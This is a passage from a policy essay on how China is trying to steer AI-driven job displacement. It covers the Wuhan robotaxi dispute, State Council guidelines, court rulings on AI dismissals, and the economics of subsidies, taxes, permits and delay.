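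In a slump, factories stop hiring and cut overtime, so workers can lose both the chance to change jobs easily and their better working conditions. If these were the main reasons workers accepted machines, complaints should become more common where jobs are scarce, even if workers' belief in progress does not change. The lack of petitions in Dongguan was observed in years when most people who lost a factory job could find another.

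## How states can steer automation by AI

Chinese officials began to treat job losses from machines as a policy problem during a dispute over driverless taxis, a decade after the robot campaigns started. Since then the central government has told officials to slow the replacement of workers by AI, but it has continued to fund AI and robots.

### From Wuhan to the "AI+" plan

In 2024 the internet company Baidu expanded its robotaxi service in Wuhan, a large city in central China. In late June a local taxi company published an open letter about its shrinking margins and drivers' falling incomes. Most of the letter was about ride-hailing apps, but the part that spread online accused technology companies of snatching drivers' "rice bowls", or livelihoods. A couple of weeks later a Baidu robotaxi hit a jaywalking pedestrian, who was not seriously injured, and the argument became a top topic on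 Chinese social media.

Sheehan writes in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* that the dispute changed how officials thought about AI and jobs, as several influential people in China's AI policy community independently said. According to one account, taxi drivers staged a "strike" by hailing robotaxis and canceling at the last minute, but Sheehan found no record of it. Sheehan also asked about a dozen Chinese policy specialists to rank seven AI risks, and jobs rose from sixth in early 2024 to second in early 2026.

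The group was small and hand-picked, and the economy had also changed. In 2016 Dongguan's vice mayor cited 1.2 job offers per applicant. In August 2025 unemployment among 16- to 24-year-olds who were not in school reached 18.9 percent. Officials might have worried about AI and jobs even without the Wuhan dispute.

That same month the State Council published its "AI+" plan, which aims for AI devices, agents and applications to reach more than 70 percent of society by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The State Council also called for assessments of the risks AI applications pose to jobs and for innovation funding to favor uses that create jobs. According to Geopolitechs' *China will release policy document on responding to the impact of AI*, it wanted the level of automation in manufacturing adjusted to keep employment stable. Dongguan, by contrast, had listed cutting staff first among its aims.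 But officials tend to work toward numerical targets, and the State Council's plan set them only for adoption.

A few months later a national standards group added voluntary guidance on assessing the employment effects of generative AI. Sheehan notes that China's rules on labeling AI-generated content also began as a loosely enforced requirement in 2021 and took four years to become precise. In June 2026 the State Council's employment plan for 2026–2030 ordered the state to track how AI creates and destroys jobs, according to The Next Web's *China's new five-year plan*.

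### The rulings on AI dismissals

Meanwhile, workers had taken employers to arbitration and to court. China's Labor Contract Law lets an employer end a contract, with 30 days' notice or an extra month's pay, if the "objective circumstances" behind it have changed so much that nobody can carry it out, and if the two sides cannot agree on new terms. Some employers argued that AI was such a change.

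In a Beijing case that became public in December 2025, a technology company switched its map data collection to AI, closed the department and dismissed an employee. The arbitrators ruled that a change in circumstances justifies dismissal only if it is unforeseeable and outside the company's control, such as a natural disaster or a new government policy. They found the dismissal unlawful because adopting AI was the company's own choice. The company had to pay 791,815 yuan, according to Stephen G. in *China on AI Job Loss*.

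A court in Hangzhou publicized a similar ruling in April 2026. An employee named Zhou earned 25,000 yuan a month checking the accuracy of text from large language models. When an AI system took over the checking, the company offered Zhou a lower post at 15,000 yuan, then dismissed Zhou for refusing it. The court found that the company was neither downsizing nor in difficulty and could still have carried out the contract, as Swezey (2026) reports in *Chinese court rules firms can't lay off workers on AI grounds*. Zhou received more than 260,000 yuan.

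In a third case, a Guangzhou company replaced a graphic designer with an AI drawing tool. The court noted that the company still employed other designers, had offered no training in the new tool and had negotiated only over severance pay.

In *AI Employment Risk Review*, a legal analysis, Zhang Ying (2026) derives a test from the three cases, under which an employer must show that the job has permanently disappeared, that it exhausted retraining and transfers, and that its offer to the worker was reasonable. The rulings don't bind courts elsewhere, although a Beijing lawyer told Stephen G. that the first case would guide local arbitrators and could influence other provinces. The rulings also leave firms free to automate the work. More than a year after losing his job, Zhou had not found a comparable one.

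### The October 2026 guidelines

On October 23, 2026, the State Council's General Office (2026) published its *Opinions on Adapting to the Development of AI Technology and Building an Employment-Friendly Mode of Development*. Two of the 18 tasks in the guidelines deal directly with displacement.

Under the first, officials should promote AI first in jobs that are dangerous or short of workers, and be careful about the scope, intensity and pace of its use in labor-intensive industries. Firms that introduce AI on a large scale are encouraged to try out an "unemployment buffer period", in which they warn affected workers in advance and help them move to other jobs. Under the second, when officials review AI projects in the field of market access that might cause a large employment shock, they must assess the risk to employment at the same time. In other fields they should make such assessments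 as circumstances allow.

| Measure | Who has to act | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on dismissal | Employers | Binding law, which workers can enforce |
| Risk assessment of market-access projects with a large job impact | Officials | An instruction, with no threshold or penalty |
| Risk assessment of other AI projects | Officials | As circumstances allow |
| Priority for dangerous jobs and jobs short of workers | Officials | General direction |
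| Caution in labor-intensive industries | Officials | General direction |
| Buffer period, with notice and help to change jobs | Employers | Encouraged only |

Of these measures, only the limits on dismissal give workers something they can claim, and those limits predate the guidelines. *The State Council Acts on AI Replacing Jobs* (Beijing News, 2026) notes that the government did not specify the length of the buffer period, the wage to be paid during it, or the industries that need assessments. The article describes a subtitle translator in Guangdong whose employer gave all the translating and checking to AI. The translator negotiated one month to look for other work. Under the guidelines, the employer would still have been free to refuse.

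Provinces can go further. In September 2026 Jiangsu said it would explore a minimum rate of human participation in labor-intensive industries, but it has not published a rate. In a plan dated November 22, Jiangsu's provincial government (2026) made job impact part of its assessments of whether a decision could threaten social stability. It also promised caution over any policy that would clearly shrink employment, which, read strictly, would rule out a program like Dongguan's.

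The state continues to fund AI and robots. The same guidelines direct state investment funds to AI companies, extend special loans to some of them and promise small firms cheaper ways to adopt the technology. Guangdong's subsidy rules run to the end of 2027. In a November commentary (2026), *Beijing Daily* gave the official position that slowing displacement means having workers prepare sooner, not having firms adopt AI more slowly.

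### Purchase subsidies and taxes

A purchase subsidy changes a decision only when the buyer would not have paid full price. In Ma's simulation of a 20 percent subsidy, about four in ten robot purchases depended on it. The other buyers would have bought robots anyway, and they collected the subsidy within the rules.

Price matters much less for AI that firms rent by the month. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI service costs 3,000 yuan a year and does a fifth of a job that costs the employer 120,000. That work is worth 24,000 yuan, so the firm gains 21,000 and would subscribe without a subsidy. A 15 percent subsidy, worth 450 yuan, would change the decision only if the service did between 2.1 and 2.5 percent of the job, or between 51 minutes and an hour of a 40-hour week.

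| | Furniture maker's robot | AI service |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per year | 100,000 yuan | 3,000 yuan |
| Labor saved per year | 96,000 yuan | 24,000 yuan |
| Value of a 15% subsidy per year | 12,000 yuan | 450 yuan |
| Decision without the subsidy | Don't buy | Subscribe |
| Decision with the subsidy | Buy | Subscribe |

A tax on AI services has the same weakness. The 10.15 percent automation tax that Acemoglu and colleagues calculated for the United States would add about 305 yuan to the cost of the service, but the service's price would have to rise eightfold before the firm stopped using it. Such a tax could raise money for displaced workers without slowing their displacement. In 2025 Lü Guoquan, a senior ACFTU official, suggested extra taxes of 0.5 to 3 percent to fund unemployment benefits.

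The real saving is usually smaller than 21,000 yuan, because people have to check the AI's work. Ekkehard Ernst, the chief macroeconomist at the International Labour Organization, calls this a "verification tax", according to *China Youth Daily*'s *The "Brief Quiet Period"* (2026). If checking takes half the time that the service saves, the firm gains 9,000 yuan, which is still twenty times the subsidy. The firm also has to find a way to profit from saving a fifth of a job, either by giving the worker other tasks or by spreading the work of five such employees over four and cutting one post. A subsidy does not make that reorganization easier.

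### Where cost still decides

Some AI requires a large upfront payment, so the robot arithmetic still applies. Suppose a small firm has to pay 60,000 yuan to connect the AI service to its own records and expects the connection to last three years. At 8 percent interest, the connection costs 24,800 yuan in the first year. The subscription raises the total to 27,800 yuan, more than the 24,000 yuan of labor the service saves. A 15 percent subsidy on both the connection and the subscription lowers the total to 23,630 yuan, so the firm goes ahead. A firm with ten employees doing the same job would save 240,000 yuan at a cost of 54,800 yuan and would not need the subsidy.

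This supports subsidizing small firms, which the guidelines favor but most Chinese robot subsidies did not target. As with robots, the risk to jobs is that subsidies will add AI systems that are barely profitable.

Cost also still limits the use of machines that do physical work. Stephen G. reports that one Chinese clothing manufacturer left an automated line idle because it cost too much to start up, and relied on experienced workers who made better clothes. *Workers in China worry over being replaced* (Chan and Fu, 2026) reports that humanoid robots already sort parcels in Chinese postal centers, though only on a small scale. A buyer subsidy could speed up their spread, much as it did for industrial robots. AI software can also be expensive for heavy users, because suppliers often charge by the amount of text a model processes. *Is AI Taking Jobs or Making Them?* (Guo, 2026) describes companies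 that want their staff to use AI but worry about the bill.

### Conditions on jobs and wages

A government can also attach conditions to its subsidies to control what a firm does after it adopts the machine, which the machine's price does not control. Dongguan's subsidies set no limit on job cuts. Japan rewards firms that promise higher pay, but a firm can raise its average pay by cutting its lowest-paid jobs.

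Since 2015, China has let firms that lay off few or no workers reclaim part of their unemployment insurance premiums. In 2026, large firms can reclaim up to 30 percent and smaller ones up to 60 percent, Xinhua reported in July 2026. Under Jiangxi province's 2026 rules, a firm qualifies if it laid off no more than 5.5 percent of its staff in the previous year, or no more than 20 percent if it has 30 or fewer insured employees.

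The refund is too small to stop a firm that gains a lot from replacing people. Suppose a smaller firm in Jiangxi has 100 employees who each cost 120,000 yuan a year. If premiums are 1 percent of that cost, the firm pays 120,000 yuan and can reclaim up to 72,000. It can lay off five people and keep the refund. A sixth layoff costs it the refund once, but if five AI services costing 15,000 yuan a year in total can do that person's whole job, the firm saves 105,000 yuan every year. The firm can also cut staff without losing the refund by not replacing people who leave, since that isn't a layoff.

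Conditions also affect only the firms that want the money. Few would accept limits on staffing to save 450 yuan on a subscription, so a job condition has to be attached to something worth more, such as a large loan or a public contract. Even then, the effect on jobs may be brief. Stephen G. cites a 2023 study in which employment rose when firms received government subsidies, but the gains reversed a year later.

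### Targeting particular jobs

A government can choose which jobs to automate instead of asking how many jobs a firm keeps. The argument for starting with dangerous jobs and vacancies is strong because robots seem to have made Chinese factories safer, and a machine that fills a vacancy displaces nobody, at least at first.

But the two instructions in the guidelines can conflict. Clothing factories are labor-intensive, so officials should be cautious there, but they are also short of workers, so officials should give them priority. An executive at a Zhejiang robot company told *Beijing News* that the clothing industry constantly needs new workers because people retire or leave. Nearly all the Guangdong manufacturers that Wu and Sun surveyed were short of workers, so a rule favoring firms with shortages would have excluded hardly any of them.

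A shortage also depends on pay. A factory that advertises a job at 3,500 yuan a month when its neighbors pay 4,500 will have a vacancy to show officials. Japan's early rules accepted a single unfilled advertisement as proof of a shortage. Subsidies for software are even harder to target, because a firm can buy an AI system to watch for gas leaks and then use it to process invoices at almost no extra cost.

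Wei Qijia, a researcher at a center under China's state planning commission, instead suggests regulating unnecessary displacement that brings society no corresponding gain, according to Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026). The proposal resembles the economists' objection to "so-so" automation. To apply it, officials would need to know how much each use of AI saves and where the displaced workers would go. Firms have the best information on the savings but little reason to share it.

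### Permits and risk assessments

Permits let the state act before any job disappears. Since 2024, China's central policy has called for officials to assess job creation and the risk of unemployment when they decide on major projects. Tiantai, a county in Zhejiang, had assessed 13 projects by the end of November 2025. The developer submits its own assessment, then the labor bureau reviews it, sometimes with outside experts. The county postponed one project, a platform for managing electricity supplies, partly because it would bring few local jobs. Postponing a project that creates few jobs is different from stopping one that destroys them, and local governments have their own reasons to want new jobs nearby.

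The risk assessments depend on firms' forecasts, as Dongguan's campaign did. Firms applying to that campaign had reason to forecast large job cuts, while firms facing a risk assessment have reason to forecast small ones. Officials could check either forecast against later payroll records, but those in Dongguan don't seem to have done so.

Permits work best where a firm already needs permission to operate. A robotaxi company cannot carry passengers without the city's consent, so Wuhan could limit the number of cars or phase them in. But an office can subscribe to an AI service without anyone's permission. Even a firm with a larger project might get around a permit requirement by dividing the project into parts that each look harmless, or by launching in a city keener to attract it.

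Jiangsu decided to include jobs in its assessments of social stability, which could give the results more weight because a local party secretary can lose a promotion over strikes. But officials who are looking for unrest may overlook people who resign quietly or don't get hired.

Lü also suggested stopping firms from replacing more than 30 percent of the workers in any one position. Lü said China could learn from practices in Spain, Korea and Japan, but neither Japan's labor-saving subsidy nor Korea's automation credit has such a cap. A firm could get around a cap by merging several positions into a larger one.

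### Dismissal law

Limits on dismissal make it more expensive to replace current employees. For an employee with five years' service who earns 10,000 yuan a month, severance pay is usually 50,000 yuan, or 100,000 if the dismissal is unlawful. If AI services costing 15,000 yuan a year can replace the whole job, the firm recovers even the higher sum in less than a year, so the law helps the worker more than it slows the firm.

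Employers can also get around it. They can cite poor performance or a reorganization, and the court will mostly check whether they followed the correct procedure. They can use short contracts and agency workers, or wait for people to leave. In Zhang Ying's example, ten people do work that three can do with AI, so seven lose their jobs although the position still exists. Firms that openly give AI as the reason are most at risk in court, which discourages the honest reporting that risk assessments need.

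Dongguan's factories also cut jobs mostly by waiting for workers to leave. Dismissal law doesn't protect the people a firm would otherwise have hired, such as a graduate looking for a programming job that no longer exists.

### How far robots are a guide to AI

The robot campaigns are mainly a warning that layoff counts can miss early job losses, because the first jobs lost to robots or AI are likely to be ones that firms never advertise. Few automating firms in Dongguan reported layoffs. Similarly, an OECD survey of 8,000 companies in 14 countries, reported by *China Youth Daily*, implies that only 1 to 2 percent of firms that use AI have cut staff because of it. The economist Cai Fang, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, notes that Chinese employers already advertise fewer jobs for new programmers.

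Robots mostly replaced manual workers, who could at least hope to move up by training as technicians. Cai argues that AI starts with relatively skilled jobs, so the people it replaces can only move down and compete for worse-paid work. Stephen G. expects low-paid workers in China to be the most exposed, because robots already serve food and deliver to hotel rooms. If both are right, AI would also threaten the jobs that workers fall back on. Many factory workers tolerated robots because they could drive a taxi or deliver meals instead, but robotaxis and delivery robots are starting to do those jobs.

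AI also spreads faster than robots. The share of Chinese industrial firms that said they used AI models and agents rose from 9.6 percent in 2024 to 47.5 percent in 2025, according to the research firm IDC, cited by Chan and Fu. Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026) gives a lower official figure of just over 30 percent of larger manufacturers by the end of 2025. Neither figure measures how much work the AI does. But while a factory needs months to install a robotic line, a city that takes two years to write rules for AI may find most of its firms already using it.

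Automation by AI is also harder for the state to observe. A robot has an invoice and a place on the factory floor, so an official can inspect it before paying the subsidy. An AI service may be a small monthly charge, or a new feature in software that the firm already has. Officials who want to know its effect on jobs have to look at hiring and pay. Jiangsu has begun to plan for this, with a monitoring platform that combines recruitment data with records of wages, electricity use and bank lending.

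### Is delay worth having?

Some people think steering can only postpone job losses. Yang Zhiming, a former vice minister of human resources, told a conference in October 2026 that nobody could stop machines from replacing people. Sheehan doubts that governments can do more than nudge AI toward uses that create jobs, because firms adopt it to make money and usually make more with fewer workers. On this view, risk assessments and limits on dismissal leave the same people out of work a few years later and make the country somewhat less productive in the meantime.

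Others value the delay itself. Shen Wei (2026), in *Slowing AI's Displacement Shock*, argues that new jobs may appear later than the old ones disappear, and in other places, so the order and timing of adoption matter even if the final number of jobs is the same. Cai calls the present a "brief quiet period" in which governments can prepare, and thinks the labor market would adjust too slowly without government help. In the United States, Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) also includes "brakes", or guardrails that buy time, among its four groups of policies.

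Delaying job cuts can reduce unemployment. In a hypothetical district, AI can do the jobs of 10,000 people, and other employers hire 2,500 people a year. If firms cut all 10,000 jobs at once, the last workers wait four years for a new job and the average wait is two years, for a total of 20,000 years of unemployment. If firms spread the cuts evenly over four years, almost nobody has to wait, but the firms pay wages for those 20,000 years.

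Those wages are mostly not a loss to the economy. While a displaced worker is unemployed, the firm saves 105,000 yuan a year and the worker loses 120,000. The difference is the 15,000 yuan spent on AI to do work the unemployed person could have done. The economy gains from replacement only when that person has something else useful to do. Beraja and Zorzi reached a related conclusion for the United States, where their best policy also slowed automation.

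The argument for delay fails if no other employers are hiring, because the district then faces the same queue of job seekers four years later. It is also weaker if neighboring districts do not wait and their firms take the orders. Sheehan suggests that China's dominance in manufacturing might let its companies keep more workers than they could have 25 years ago. Stephen G. describes firms under pressure from fierce competition, tariffs and falling prices, which suggests the opposite. If firms delay by hiring nobody new, they protect current employees but harm young people looking for work.

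Giving workers more time also helps them little if they have no other jobs to move into. The online retailer JD.com plans to send 700,000 delivery and other manual workers to technical schools to learn robot maintenance and repair. The company is unusually rich and willing to pay, but Zhang Ying reports that maintenance is expected to provide only about 10,000 jobs, or one for every 70 people trained.

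China has spent much more on displaced workers before. Between 2016 and 2020 the central government committed 100 billion yuan to support an estimated 1.3 million people who lost jobs in coal mining, about 77,000 yuan each. Stephen G. describes the mining city of Wuhai, where the money paid for severance, early retirement and overdue wages, and no petitions were reported. Guangdong's current retraining program comes to about 1,700 yuan per worker. Matching the coal program would be hard now, because many local governments are in debt and some cannot pay their own staff on time. Xi Jinping has also warned against "welfarism", which he says makes people idle.

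In *How to View the Impact of AI on Employment?*, Cai treats disruption as inevitable and would use the quiet period before it to change who gets help, by reforming social welfare and household registration. Household registration reform would matter most to migrants, who could then stay in the city and use its schools and services while they looked for another job.
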